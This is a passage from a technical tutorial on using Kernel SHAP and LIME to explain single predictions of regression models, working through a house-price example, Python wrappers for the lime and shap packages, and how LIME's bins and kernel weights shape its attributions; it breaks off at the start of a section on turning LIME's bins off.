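# Kernel SHAP and LIME for explaining single predictions of a regression model

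## What it means to explain one prediction of a regression model

A regression model estimates a number from known facts about a case, called features. For example, it might estimate the price of a house from its size and age, or the flow of a river from rainfall and temperature. An algorithm trains the model on past cases with known answers, adjusting it until its estimates come close to those answers. The trained model is a function that takes a row of feature values and returns one number. LIME and Kernel SHAP each explain a single prediction by giving every feature an attribution, a positive or negative amount that represents the feature's contribution to that prediction.

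Some regression models hardly need a separate explanation method. In *Localized Explainability for Machine Learning Valuation Models*, Ellens and Hosseinian give the formula value = 625 × total area − 1,600 × age. A reader can see that each extra unit of area adds $625 and each year of age removes $1,600, whatever the house. The standard way to fit such a formula is ordinary least squares, which picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors on past cases. Ellens and Hosseinian describe this kind of model as easy to explain but limited in accuracy. Random forests, which average the estimates of many decision trees, and neural networks can follow curved relationships and cases where the worth of one feature depends on another, but neither comes with a formula that a person could read.

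### Why one prediction may need explaining

One of Ellens and Hosseinian's cases is a detached house in a neighborhood where the typical home is valued at $696,000. Their model predicts $1,051,000 for this house. The corporation's assessments feed into property tax, so an owner would have good reason to ask where the extra $355,000 comes from. Neither the model's average error across Ontario nor a list of the features that matter most in general would explain that difference.

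Developers also want explanations because they can reveal data leaks. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, describes a dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the outcome to be predicted. Accuracy on held-out data cannot expose such a leak, because the held-out data contain it too. An explanation would list the ID number among the reasons for a prediction, where a developer could notice it.

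The LIME researchers also tested their explanations on people. They deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so that the model relied on the snow. They then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Before seeing any explanations, ten students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterward, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. This is weak evidence about subtler faults, because the group was small and the planted fault becomes obvious once an explanation highlights it.

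The *Methods Overview* chapter of Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2025) suggests explaining unusual cases first, such as the prediction with the worst error. Molnar is more doubtful about using LIME or SHAP to justify a high-stakes decision to the person it affects. Such an explanation is itself a kind of model of the regression model, and it can have errors of its own.

### Local and model-agnostic

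Both methods are local, which means they explain the prediction for one row of feature values, the explained row. A global method describes the model's behavior over a whole dataset. For example, Palmer (2024) uses machine-learning models of house prices and measures the slope of the average prediction as one feature varies. For an ordinary linear regression, that slope equals the coefficient. This slope may suit a study of the housing market, but it can mislead about a particular house. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a feature that matters globally may not matter locally, and vice versa. In LIME, "local" also means that the explanation should match the model near the explained row but need not match it further away, which Ribeiro and colleagues call local fidelity.

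Both methods are also model-agnostic. They treat the model as a black box, using its predictions but not its coefficients, trees or layers, so the same code can explain a random forest and the neural network that later replaces it. The drawback is that the explanation has to be based entirely on the model's predictions for perturbed samples, which are artificial rows the explainer makes by changing some of the feature values.

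### A contribution compared with what?

For a linear formula, *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) defines a feature's global attribution as its coefficient and its local attribution as the coefficient times the feature's value. This local attribution measures the feature from zero, which is unrealistic for a feature such as the area of a house. In *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) instead multiply the coefficient by the difference between the feature's value and a reference value.

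The two-feature formula above predicts $1,234,000 for a house with an area of 2,000 and an age of 10, and $889,500 for a reference house with an area of 1,500 and an age of 30. The difference in area contributes 625 × 500 = $312,500, and the difference in age contributes −1,600 × −20 = $32,000. These contributions add up to $344,500, exactly the difference between the two predictions.

Letzgus and colleagues stress that a regression model's attributions have the same unit as its prediction, which is dollars in this example, whereas a classifier's score usually has no unit that means much to the user. The attributions can be read as dollar amounts only if they add up to the amount being explained. But a correct total does not prove that the split is right, because anyone can rescale arbitrary scores until they add up.

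They also argue that the question itself should include the reference. "Why does the model value this item at 1,200 dollars?" is incomplete, and can be answered once it names a reference, as in "Why 1,200, when it usually goes for 1,000?" They illustrate this with an auction in which the highest bid sets the price and two bidders offer 1,100 and 900 dollars. Measured from a price of zero, the bidders share the credit roughly equally, since either bid alone would have raised the price well above zero. If the seller will not sell below 1,000 dollars and the price is measured from there, the first bidder gets all the credit.

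Whatever the reference, the attributions describe the model. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish them from causal effects, which can't be estimated without assumptions about how the data arose that studies rarely state. A positive attribution to a garage shows how the model used the garage in its estimate, but not whether building one would raise the sale price.

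### The additive form

LIME and Kernel SHAP both express their answer in the same form. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named the methods that use it additive feature attribution methods. With three features, the form is

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + φ₃z₃

Each z is 1 when its feature is present, meaning the feature keeps its value from the explained row, and 0 when the feature is absent. The constant φ₀ is the estimate with every feature absent, and each φ after it is the attribution of one feature. When every z is 1, the sum should be close to the model's prediction for the explained row. Lundberg and Lee call an exact match "local accuracy". Kernel SHAP has this property by construction, but LIME in general does not.

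A trained model expects a value for every feature, so switching a feature off means putting another value in its place, and the attributions depend on that value. Sarpong and Commey show this with the model f = x₁x₂ at the row (1, 1), where the prediction is 1. If absent features are set to 0, the product is 0 unless both features are present, so each receives ½. If absent features instead take their values from the reference row (1, 0), the first feature already has its reference value, so it receives 0 and the second receives 1. Both answers are correct for their own reference. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that a user should report the assumptions along with the numbers.

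### Weighted least squares

Both methods find the φ values by fitting the additive form to the model's outputs with weighted least squares. This minimizes the sum of weight × (output − fitted value)², so observations with larger weights have more influence on the fit. For example, fitting a single constant to the prices 200 and 300 gives 250 with equal weights and 225 with weights of 3 and 1.

Here the observations are perturbed samples, and the target values are the model's own predictions for them. The fitted formula is the surrogate model, a simple approximation of the complicated one. Past sale prices scatter around a fitted line because buyers and houses vary in ways that no feature records. A deterministic model's predictions have no such noise, so the surrogate's errors come from nonlinear effects or interactions between features that a plain sum cannot reproduce.

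The multiplying model shows what the weights do. Two switches can be set in four ways, and if absent features take the value 0, the model returns 1 only when both switches are on.

| Features present | Model's answer | Surrogate, equal weights | Surrogate, huge weights on the first and last rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| first only | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| second only | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
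| both | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

No constant plus two terms can match all four of the model's outputs, so the size of the error on each row depends on the weights. Equal weights spread the error evenly, and the surrogate gives 0.75 for the explained row, where the model's output is 1. Very large weights on the first and last rows shift the error to the middle two. Both fits give each feature a term of ½ and differ only in the constant, but this is because the example is symmetric. Weighting the second row more than the third would have made the two terms differ. Much of the difference between LIME and Kernel SHAP lies in the weights they use and in what they substitute for an absent feature.

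### Where the two methods came from

Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016. Their paper presents the algorithm as one for "any classifier or regressor", although its title mentions only classifiers and its experiments use text and images. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in 2017, after noticing that six existing methods, including LIME, shared the additive form. Kernel SHAP keeps LIME's regression but replaces its weights, which Lundberg and Lee considered heuristic, with weights that make the fit return Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley developed these values in 1953 to share credit in cooperative games. Sarpong and Commey trace the use of Shapley values for explaining predictions to earlier work by Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, in which the feature contributions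 already added up to the difference between the expected output and the prediction.

Both methods are still widely used, and their weaknesses are well known. *Which LIME Should I Trust?* (2025) surveys the many variants that researchers have built to fix LIME's problems with fidelity and stability, and Lei, Kacker and Kuhn (2026) propose another in *ABLE*. Shapley values take a lot of computation and don't include a measure of their own uncertainty, as RC Trust's *Making shapley values useful for scientific inference* notes.

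### A house price to explain

One small model is enough to follow both methods by hand. It estimates the price of a house, in thousands of dollars, from three features:

f = 50 + 3A + 0.02AQ − G

A is the floor area above some minimum, Q is a score for the location, and G is the age of the house. Each feature is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100, and the three are independent.

The row to explain is a house with A = 55, Q = 90 and G = 20. Its predicted price is 50 + 165 + 99 − 20 = 294, or $294,000. Each feature averages 50, and because A and Q are independent, their product averages 50 × 50 = 2,500. The average prediction is therefore 50 + 150 + 50 − 50 = 200, which is 94 below the prediction for this house.

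Age is easy to explain because each extra year lowers the price by 1, whatever the other features are. Floor area and location are harder because of the term 0.02AQ. One more unit of floor area adds 3 + 0.02Q to the price, which is 4.8 for this house but 4 for a house with a location score of 50. The term adds 99 to this house's price, and it belongs to neither feature alone because all of it would disappear if either feature were zero. An additive explanation has one term per feature and none for joint amounts, so it has to divide the 99 somehow.

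The formula is shown here so that readers can check each explanation against it. LIME and Kernel SHAP use only the prices the model returns for the rows they submit. Each method uses those prices to explain how a floor area of 55, a location score of 90 and an age of 20 account for a predicted price of 294.

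## Preparing the prediction function

LIME and Kernel SHAP query a model through its prediction function, which takes many rows of feature values and returns one number for each row. Their standard Python implementations are the packages lime and shap. The house-price model from the previous section makes a short prediction function:

```python
import numpy as np

def house_price(X):
    A, Q, G = X[:, 0], X[:, 1], X[:, 2]
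    return 50 + 3*A + 0.02*A*Q - G

house_price(np.array([[55, 90, 20]]))    # array([294.])
```

X is a two-dimensional array from numpy, Python's standard array library, with one row per house and one column per feature. The last line needs double brackets because even a single house must be passed as a table with one row.

### What each package sends and expects back

According to the LIME documentation, the prediction function for a regression model should be the model's `predict` method. Most LIME examples use `predict_proba`, which returns class probabilities and is for classifiers. LIME calls the function once per explanation with an array of 5,000 rows by default. The first row is the one being explained, and the rest are perturbed samples. The function should return a one-dimensional array with one prediction per row.

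Some models return a two-dimensional array instead. In a copy of LIME's source code on Hugging Face, regression mode keeps the first column of such an array and drops the others without a warning. This is harmless for a neural network that returns its predictions as a single column, with shape (n, 1). But if a model returns low, middle and high estimates for each house, LIME explains the low one. To explain the middle estimate, the user has to select it inside the function with `model.predict(X)[:, 1]`.

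According to the SHAP documentation, the function passed to `KernelExplainer`, the shap class for Kernel SHAP, may return either a vector or a matrix with one column per output. If it returns a vector, the attributions have one row per explained row and one column per feature, so their shape for the single house is (1, 3). A matrix adds a last axis for the outputs, so an (n, 1) output gives attributions of shape (1, 3, 1). The numbers are the same, but code that expects two axes may fail. The user can take `[:, :, 0]` from the result or, more simply, have the function return a vector.

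Older examples can mislead because shap returned a list with one array per output until version 0.45.0, released in March 2024 (SHAP, *Release notes*, 2026). *SHAP Values for Multi-Output Regression Models* (coryroyce, 2021) explains a network's predictions for 50 rows, with ten features and five outputs, and uses `shap_values[0]` to get the attributions for the first output. In a current version, the same expression returns the first row's attributions for all five outputs. The change also broke other packages, one of which produced the error in the GitHub issue *shap_values should be 2d, instead shape=(200, 21, 2)!*.

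### Wrappers for three common models

Many models need no extra code. SHAP's *Diabetes regression with scikit-learn* passes a neural network's prediction method, `nn.predict`, directly to `KernelExplainer`, because scikit-learn regressors return a vector when there is one target. Other models need a wrapper function that converts the input, calls the model and converts the output.

A model may need named columns, usually in a DataFrame, the table type of the pandas library. Passing shap a DataFrame as background data does not solve this. In the shap code reproduced in Snyk's *How to use the shap.common.DenseData function in shap*, the package converts the table to a plain array unless the user sets `keep_index`. The wrapper has to put the names back:

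```python
columns = ["area", "location", "age"]

def predict_named(X):
    table = pd.DataFrame(X, columns=columns)
    return np.asarray(model.predict(table))
```

AutoGluon, a library that trains models automatically, uses the same approach in its shap wrapper. The `np.asarray` call matters for LIME, which rejects a pandas Series even when it has the right length. In R, the *kernelshap* package passes its prediction function the same kind of table the user supplied, so a data frame keeps its column names.

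A second kind of model needs preprocessed features, for example columns scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The wrapper can do the preprocessing itself:

```python
def predict_raw(X):
    table = pd.DataFrame(X, columns=columns)
    return model.predict(preprocessor.transform(table))
```

If the preprocessing and the model already form one scikit-learn pipeline, `pipeline.predict(table)` replaces the last line. Salesforce's *TabularExplainer for house-price prediction (regression)* similarly gives its explainer a `preprocess` function along with a random forest, so LIME and SHAP both work on the original columns. Scaling a column would not change Kernel SHAP's attributions, since each scaled value stands for one original value, but it would make the explanation harder to read. For example, a location score of 75 would appear as about 0.87.

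For neural networks, the wrapper also has to deal with the (n, 1) output. The first function below is for a network built with Keras and the second for one built with PyTorch, which needs its own array type, the tensor:

```python
def predict_keras(X):
    return net.predict(X, verbose=0)[:, 0]

def predict_torch(X):
    with torch.no_grad():
        y = net(torch.as_tensor(X, dtype=torch.float32))
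    return y.numpy()[:, 0]
```

Before using the PyTorch version, the user should call `net.eval()`. Otherwise a network with dropout, which switches off random units during training, will predict a different price each time for the same house.

### Attributions take the function's units

The attributions describe whatever number the function returns. The California housing data in the Salesforce example record prices in units of $100,000, so an attribution of 0.5 means $50,000. A linear change of units only rescales the attributions. If a developer trains a model on (price − 200) / 100, the prediction of 294 becomes 0.94 and every attribution is divided by 100.

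Logarithms are different. Developers often train house-price models on the logarithm of the price, because prices vary by percentages more than by fixed amounts. Suppose that a model with two features, a size factor S and a location factor L, predicts

price = 100 × S × L, in thousands of dollars.

The house to explain has S = 2 and L = 3, so its price is 600. The reference house has S = 1 and L = 1, so its price is 100. On the log scale the product becomes a sum, so size and location have separate effects of ln 2 = 0.69 and ln 3 = 1.10.

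On the price scale, the effect of each feature depends on the other. Increasing the size adds 100 before the location changes and 300 after. The Shapley value for size is the average over the two orders, 200. Changing the location adds 200 before the size increases and 400 after, so its Shapley value is 300.

| Function returns | Reference | Size | Location | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log of price | 4.61 | +0.69 | +1.10 | 6.40 |
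| price | 100 | +200 | +300 | 600 |

Taking the exponential of the log attributions gives 2 for size and 3 for location. These are multipliers of the price, not the values in the second row. Dividing the $500,000 difference in proportion to the log attributions gives $193,000 and $307,000, which have the right total but are not the Shapley values of the price.

An attribution can even have different signs on the price and log scales when the background data contain more than one row. Suppose two background houses have S = 1, one with L = 1 and the other with L = 9. Their prices are 100 and 900, which average 500. A house with S = 1 and L = 4 costs 400, so location's attribution is −100 on the price scale. On the log scale, the average of ln 100 and ln 900 is ln 300, so location's attribution is ln 400 − ln 300 = +0.29. Both are correct, since 400 is below the arithmetic mean of the two prices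 and above their geometric mean.

A reader who wants dollars therefore needs a function that undoes the logarithm before the explainer sees the output:

```python
def predict_price(X):
    return np.exp(log_model.predict(X))
```

`KernelExplainer` also has a `link` setting that transforms the output. A regression user should keep the default, `"identity"`, because the other named option, `"logit"`, is for probabilities and is undefined for a value such as a price of 294.

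### Categorical columns

Some features are categories, such as the type of heating in a house. The LIME documentation requires whole-number codes for these columns. The user lists their positions in `categorical_features` and the labels for the codes in `categorical_names`. If heating is the fourth column, its position is 3, because Python counts from 0:

```python
heating = ["electric", "gas", "oil"]       # codes 0, 1, 2

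explainer = LimeTabularExplainer(
    coded_train, mode="regression",
    feature_names=columns + ["heating"],
    categorical_features=[3],
    categorical_names={3: heating})

def predict_coded(X):
    table = pd.DataFrame(X, columns=columns + ["heating"])
    table["heating"] = [heating[int(c)] for c in X[:, 3]]
    return pipeline.predict(table)
```

The labels have to follow the order of the codes, because LIME uses each code as a position in the list. A list in the wrong order produces a plausible explanation for "heating=gas" when the house has oil. Omitting `categorical_features` is worse, because LIME would then treat heating as a quantity and could send the model a house with heating type 1.6. A LIME tutorial on nbviewer explains that the package counts how often each value of a categorical column occurs, but computes a mean, a standard deviation and quartiles for a numerical one.

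Many models need one-hot columns instead, with a separate 0/1 column for each category. Kernel SHAP treats each of these columns as a feature, which splits the effect of heating into several attributions. It also creates impossible houses. If the explained house has oil heating and the background house has gas, combining the first house's oil column with the second's gas column gives a house with both, and the opposite combination gives a house with no heating.

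Adding up the attributions split across a category's columns does not always correct them. Suppose a model values each unit of floor area at 20 if the gas column is 1, at 5 if only the oil column is 1, and at 0 if neither is 1. It predicts 10 for an oil-heated house with two units of floor area, and 20 for the background house, which has one unit and gas heating.

| Treatment of heating | Gas column | Oil column | Heating in total | Floor area |
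|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate one-hot columns | −25.8 | +4.2 | −21.7 | +11.7 |
| One feature | – | – | −22.5 | +12.5 |

The values in each row add up to the difference of −10. The first row also has a different value for floor area, because its average includes the model's predictions for houses with two kinds of heating or none.

Seldon's *Handling categorical variables with KernelSHAP* compares the two treatments using alibi, Seldon's explanation library. The model is a logistic regression that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. Encoding turns its 12 features into 49 columns, 45 of them from eight categorical features. Adding up the separate attributions and switching each categorical feature's columns together ranked the 12 features in the same order. This is limited evidence for how the treatments compare on models with interactions, because a logistic regression adds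 up its features' effects on the log-odds scale that Seldon explained. Both rankings also differed from the exact calculation, placing race last instead of sixth, which Seldon attributes partly to a small background dataset.

Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.shap_wrappers* shows that alibi switches columns together by giving shap the background data in a `DenseData` object, with a name and a list of column numbers for each group. Seldon also mentions a third option, combining the encoder with the model, as the `predict_coded` function above does. This function receives one heating column, and the pipeline creates the one-hot columns only after the explainer has chosen a valid code. Both packages can use the same function and coded rows, which also makes their outputs easier to compare.

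### Errors and how they show

Several mistakes stop the explanation with a message, although the message does not always point to the cause.

| Mistake | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| LIME's `mode` left at its default, `"classification"`, with a vector output | `NotImplementedError` about classifiers without probability scores |
| The same, with an (n, 1) output | a warning that probabilities do not sum to 1, then an `IndexError` |
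| LIME receives a pandas Series | `ValueError` asking for single-dimensional numpy arrays |
| LIME receives a Python list | `AttributeError`, because a list has no `shape` |
| The function works on one row only, for example with `X[0]` in place of `X[:, 0]` | an error about mismatched lengths |
| The model cannot read a plain array | the model's own error |

The `IndexError` occurs because classification mode explains the second column by default, and an (n, 1) output has only one. If the model has two outputs, LIME gives the warning and then explains the second, whereas regression mode would explain the first. In the last case, shap also prints "Provided model function fails when applied to the provided data set." A traceback on Lightrun shows this line followed by a `TypeError` from a PyTorch model.

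Mistakes that raise no error are more dangerous. If a developer passes scaled features to `house_price`, which expects the original ones, the function receives the explained row as roughly (0.17, 1.39, −1.04) and returns a price of about 52 instead of 294. Kernel SHAP's attributions would still add up exactly, but to the wrong price. The user can detect the mistake from the total only by comparing it with a prediction made outside the explainer.

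Another mistake that raises no error is calling `fit_transform` instead of `transform` inside the wrapper. The scaler then computes new averages from each batch of perturbed samples, so the predicted price of a house depends on the other rows in the batch. If each house were sent alone, all its scaled features would be 0, and the model would predict the same price for every house.

A short test on a few rows with known predictions catches these mistakes before either explainer runs:

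```python
out = predict(rows)                            # rows: plain 2-D array
assert isinstance(out, np.ndarray)
assert out.shape == (len(rows),)
assert np.allclose(out, known_predictions)
assert np.allclose(out[0], predict(rows[:1])[0])
```

The third check fails if the inputs are scaled wrongly or the prices are left as logarithms. The last check passes the first row to the function again on its own, and fails if the prediction depends on the other rows in the batch or on chance.

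## Running LIME's tabular explainer in regression mode

The lime package needs two calls to explain a row of a table. One builds an explainer from the training data, and the other applies it to the row:

```python
from lime.lime_tabular import LimeTabularExplainer

rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
train = rng.uniform(0, 100, size=(10_000, 3))
names = ["area", "location", "age"]

explainer = LimeTabularExplainer(
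    train, mode="regression",
    feature_names=names, random_state=0)

row = np.array([55.0, 90.0, 20.0])
exp = explainer.explain_instance(
    row, house_price, num_features=3, num_samples=5000)

exp.as_list()                  # (condition, coefficient) pairs
exp.intercept[1], exp.local_pred, exp.score
```

The house-price model is a formula and has no training set, so the code generates 10,000 houses whose features take random values between 0 and 100. In a real project, `train` would hold the model's training features as a NumPy array, such as `X_train.to_numpy()`. LIME does not need the sale prices. The row being explained has to be a one-dimensional array, although LIME passes two-dimensional arrays to the prediction function.

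The newest release on piwheels' *lime* page is version 0.2.0.1, from June 2020.

For this house, LIME's coefficients are about +67.7 for area, +51.0 for location and +50.0 for age, and the intercept is 157.8. These add up to about 326.4, while the model predicts 294. The surrogate's weighted R-squared, the share of the variation in the model's predictions that it reproduces, is about 0.14. LIME's output approaches these values as the number of samples grows, ignoring a small penalty in the final regression. A single run with 5,000 samples usually gives coefficients within a few units of these.

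### Bins and perturbed samples

While building the explainer, LIME computes the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of each numerical column and uses them as borders between four bins. For the house data, the borders are close to 25, 50 and 75. A value exactly on a border belongs to the lower bin. LIME also stores the mean and standard deviation of the training values in each bin. For areas between 50 and 75, these are about 62.5 and 7.2.

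Columns with many repeated values get fewer bins. For example, if 60% of houses have no garage, the 25th and 50th percentiles of the number of garage spaces are both 0, so LIME merges the two borders. The lowest bin then contains 60% of the houses, and two smaller bins share the rest. For a column that the user lists as categorical, each category is its own bin.

The `discretizer` setting changes the bins. `"decile"` makes ten, and `"entropy"` chooses the borders by fitting a classification tree to `training_labels`. The `"entropy"` option therefore needs class labels, such as cheap and expensive, and does not suit raw prices.

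To make each perturbed sample, LIME picks a random bin for each feature, with a probability equal to the bin's share of the training rows. It then draws a value from a normal distribution with the bin's stored mean and standard deviation, cut off at the bin's limits. LIME samples numerical features from one normal distribution per column, as its documentation describes, only when the user turns the bins off.

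LIME samples each feature independently of the others. Even if room count rises with house size in the training data, the samples will include tiny houses with eight rooms. The model's predicted prices for these houses affect the explanation, whether or not the training data contained any like them.

The explained row does not affect how LIME draws the other samples, so a small, old house in a poor location would get samples from the same distribution as this one. LIME makes the explanation local only in the next two steps, when it compares each sample with the explained row and assigns it a weight.

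### Bin indicators

LIME replaces each sampled value with a bin indicator, which is 1 if the value falls in the same bin as the explained row's value and 0 otherwise. The model receives the actual values, but the surrogate model is a regression of the predicted prices on the indicators alone. Here are the explained row and four possible samples, with the weights that the next part derives:

| Area | Location | Age | Predicted price | Indicators | Weight |
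|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 90 | 20 | 294 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 70 | 95 | 5 | 388 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 60 | 80 | 70 | 256 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 85 | 40 | 151 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 40 | 60 | 66 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.41 |

The top two rows have identical indicators and weights, so the surrogate must give them the same fitted price, even though the model's predictions differ by 94. The output labels the bins `50.00 < area <= 75.00`, `location > 75.00` and `age <= 25.00`, though the borders may differ slightly. The coefficient of +50.0 therefore applies to the house being in the newest quarter, not to each year of age.

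### How little the weights fall

LIME weights each sample by its distance from the explained row, measured on the indicators. If k of the d features have changed bin, the Euclidean distance is √k. The package's kernel function is

weight = √exp(−distance² / width²) = exp(−k / (2 × width²))

The default kernel width is 0.75√d, so 2 × width² = 2 × 0.5625 × d = 1.125d, and

weight = exp(−k / (1.125d))

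The farthest possible sample differs from the explained house in every feature's bin, so k = d and its weight is exp(−1/1.125) = 0.41, compared with 1 for a sample that shares every bin. These weights are the same for any number of features.

Most samples are also far from the explained row. For each feature, a sample falls in the same bin as the explained row with probability ¼, so with three features only about 78 of the 5,000 samples (1 in 64) match on all of them.

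| Features that changed bin | Weight | Share of samples | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 0.74 | 14.1% | 19.8% |
| 2 | 0.55 | 42.2% | 44.3% |
| 3 | 0.41 | 42.2% | 32.9% |

Samples that share no bins with the house carry 33% of the weight, and samples that match it in every bin carry 3%. More features make this worse. Seven features with four bins each have 16,384 combinations, so most runs of 5,000 samples contain no full match apart from the explained row. With 20 features, a typical sample differs from the explained row in 15 bins and has a weight of 0.51, and nearly all the weights lie between 0.43 and 0.61. The default explanation is then close to an unweighted regression over the whole range of the training data, so it is not very local.

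A user can pass a smaller `kernel_width`, but the explanations become somewhat less repeatable, and a principled value is hard to find. According to *LIME and Neighborhood*, a chapter from LMU Munich, the definition of the neighborhood is crucial but arbitrary without prior information, and it is harder to justify for models with many features than for simple descriptive statistics. A narrow kernel also cannot distinguish between houses in the same bins as this one, because they all have weight 1. As the width shrinks, the surrogate's prediction for this house approaches 334, the average price for its combination of bins, rather than 294.

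*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyzes the default method mathematically and gives the default width as √(0.75d). For three features that is 1.5, whereas the code gives 1.3. With a width of 1.5, the farthest sample would have a weight of 0.51. Reproducing the package's output by hand requires the code's width.

### Feature selection and the final fit

Before the final regression, LIME chooses which features to keep. The `num_features` setting limits the number and is 10 by default. With the default `feature_selection="auto"`, the method depends on that limit:

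- If the limit is 6 or less, LIME uses forward selection. It starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that raises the weighted R-squared the most.
- If the limit is above 6, LIME fits all the features at once and keeps those with the largest coefficients in absolute value, each multiplied by the explained row's entry in the regression. With bins that entry is always 1.

The user can also choose `"lasso_path"`, which uses a regression that drops weak features, or `"none"`, which keeps every feature regardless of the limit.

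With `num_features=3`, LIME keeps all of the house's features. With `num_features=2`, it would keep area and either location or age. The coefficients of location and age, 51.0 and 50.0, are so close that which one it keeps depends largely on the random samples. If LIME drops age, the intercept absorbs age's average effect and rises from 157.8 to 173.3, and the surrogate's prediction becomes 291.9. This is much closer to 294 than the three-feature prediction of 326.4, but only because two errors cancel. A close match between the surrogate's prediction and the model's is therefore weak evidence that the coefficients are right.

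The last step is a ridge regression, which is weighted least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. It minimizes

sum of weight × (predicted price − fitted price)² + sum of squared coefficients

The penalty matters little at the default sample size. For the house, it shrinks each coefficient by about 0.2%, which lowers the area coefficient from 67.7 to 67.5. Garreau and von Luxburg likewise treat the result as close to ordinary least squares. With only 50 samples, the same penalty would shrink the coefficients by about 15%. Passing scikit-learn's `LinearRegression()` as `model_regressor` removes the penalty.

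### What the coefficients converge to

Garreau and von Luxburg prove that as the number of samples grows, LIME's coefficients approach fixed values, which they give as explicit formulas. For each feature the formula amounts to a difference between two averages:

coefficient = (weighted average prediction when the indicator is 1) − (weighted average prediction when the indicator is 0)

This simple form arises because LIME draws the features independently and weights each sample by a product with one factor for each feature that changed bin. The indicators are therefore uncorrelated in the weighted sample, so the regression can estimate each coefficient as if the other features were not there.

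For a linear model, with a coefficient λ for the feature in question, the formula becomes

LIME's coefficient = λ × (average value in the explained row's bin − average value in the other bins)

A feature that the model ignores has λ = 0 and gets a coefficient of 0, as a user would hope. The formula does not include the kernel width, and it depends on the explained row's value only through the bin that value falls in.

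The house-price model is linear in age, so the formula applies. This house's bin has an average age of 12.5, and the other three bins average 62.5. Since λ is −1, the coefficient is −1 × (12.5 − 62.5) = +50.

The model multiplies area by location, so the coefficient of each also depends on the weighted average of the other. A feature stays in its bin with probability 0.25 and a weight factor of 1, and leaves it with probability 0.75 and a weight factor of 0.744. The bin's share of the total weight is therefore 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.744) = 0.31. This gives weighted averages of 51.0 for area and 53.0 for location.

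- **Area.** The house's bin averages 62.5 and the others 45.8, a difference of 16.7. Each unit is worth 3 + 0.02 × 53.0 = 4.06, so the coefficient is +67.7.
- **Location.** The bin averages 87.5 and the others 37.5, a difference of 50. Each point is worth 0.02 × 51.0 = 1.02, so the coefficient is +51.0.

The kernel has a weak effect. The value of 4.06 per unit of area is close to the 4 that applies to a house with an average location score, and well below the 4.8 that applies to this house.

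The weighted average price of all the samples is 210.0. Subtracting 0.31 times each coefficient from it leaves the intercept, 157.8, which is the fitted price of a house that shares no bin with the explained one. Adding the three coefficients to the intercept gives the surrogate's prediction of 326.4. The surrogate mainly approximates the average price in the house's combination of bins, 334.4, and this house is cheaper than that average because its area is near the bottom of its bin and its age near the top.

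The R-squared is low because an indicator of 0 covers three different bins. For example, if location and age are average, the model predicts 40 for a house with an area of 10 and 360 for one with an area of 90. The area indicator is 0 for both houses, so the surrogate has to give them the same prediction.

### What the bins do to an explanation

Every house with an area between 50 and 75, a location score above 75 and an age up to 25 gets the same explanation, apart from random variation. Their predicted prices range from about 250 to 425. On the other hand, two nearly identical houses can get very different explanations if a border separates them. The area coefficient can take only four values when location and age stay the same:

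| Area of the house | Average area in its bin | Average in the other bins | Area's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25 | 12.5 | 62.5 | −203.0 |
| 25–50 | 37.5 | 54.2 | −67.7 |
| 50–75 | 62.5 | 45.8 | +67.7 |
| 75–100 | 87.5 | 37.5 | +203.0 |

If the area falls from 51 to 49, the coefficient flips from +67.7 to −67.7 and the surrogate's prediction drops from 326.4 to 223.6, while the model's own prediction only falls from 274.8 to 265.2. The negative coefficient means that houses in this bin are cheaper on average than houses in the other bins combined. It does not mean that more area lowers the price, since more area raises the price of every house in this model. A house with an area of 26 also gets −67.7, and it means the same thing there.

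The number of bins matters as well. Garreau and von Luxburg show that using five bins instead of four can cancel coefficients. The house-price example shows why. With five bins, an area of 55 falls in the middle one, from 40 to 60, where the average is 50. The other four average 10, 30, 70 and 90, which is also 50 overall. The difference is 0, so LIME gives no credit to area, the feature that affects the price most. The lime package has no built-in option for five bins, but a few lines of code reproduce the effect:

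```python
from lime.discretize import BaseDiscretizer

class FiveBins(BaseDiscretizer):
    def bins(self, data, labels):
        return [np.percentile(data[:, j], [20, 40, 60, 80])
                for j in self.to_discretize]

five = LimeTabularExplainer(
    train, mode="regression", feature_names=names,
    discretizer=FiveBins(train, [], names, random_state=0),
    random_state=0)
```

With the built-in `"decile"` option, area's coefficient is +22.4. For the same house and model, the coefficient is 67.7, 22.4 or 0, depending on a setting that many users never look at. Any odd number of equally filled bins includes a middle one, so some rows will have this problem. Four bins avoid an exact cancellation for evenly spread data, but the two middle bins still get coefficients only a third as large as those of the outer bins.

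Garreau and von Luxburg also warn that LIME can produce misleading artifacts for models that split the data into regions, such as decision trees. Suppose that a tree adds 100 to a house's predicted price if the area is above 60 and nothing otherwise. A house with an area of 55 falls in a bin that runs from 50 to 75. About 65% of the values LIME samples in that bin are above 60, compared with a third of the values in the other bins. LIME therefore gives area a coefficient of about +31, even though the tree adds nothing to this house's price. Random forests and boosted trees contain many such splits. Averaging over many trees can soften the effect, but a user who explains a tree model should check whether an important split lies inside the explained row's bin.

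### Turning the bins off

With `discretize_continuous=False`, LIME works with the numerical values themselves:

```python
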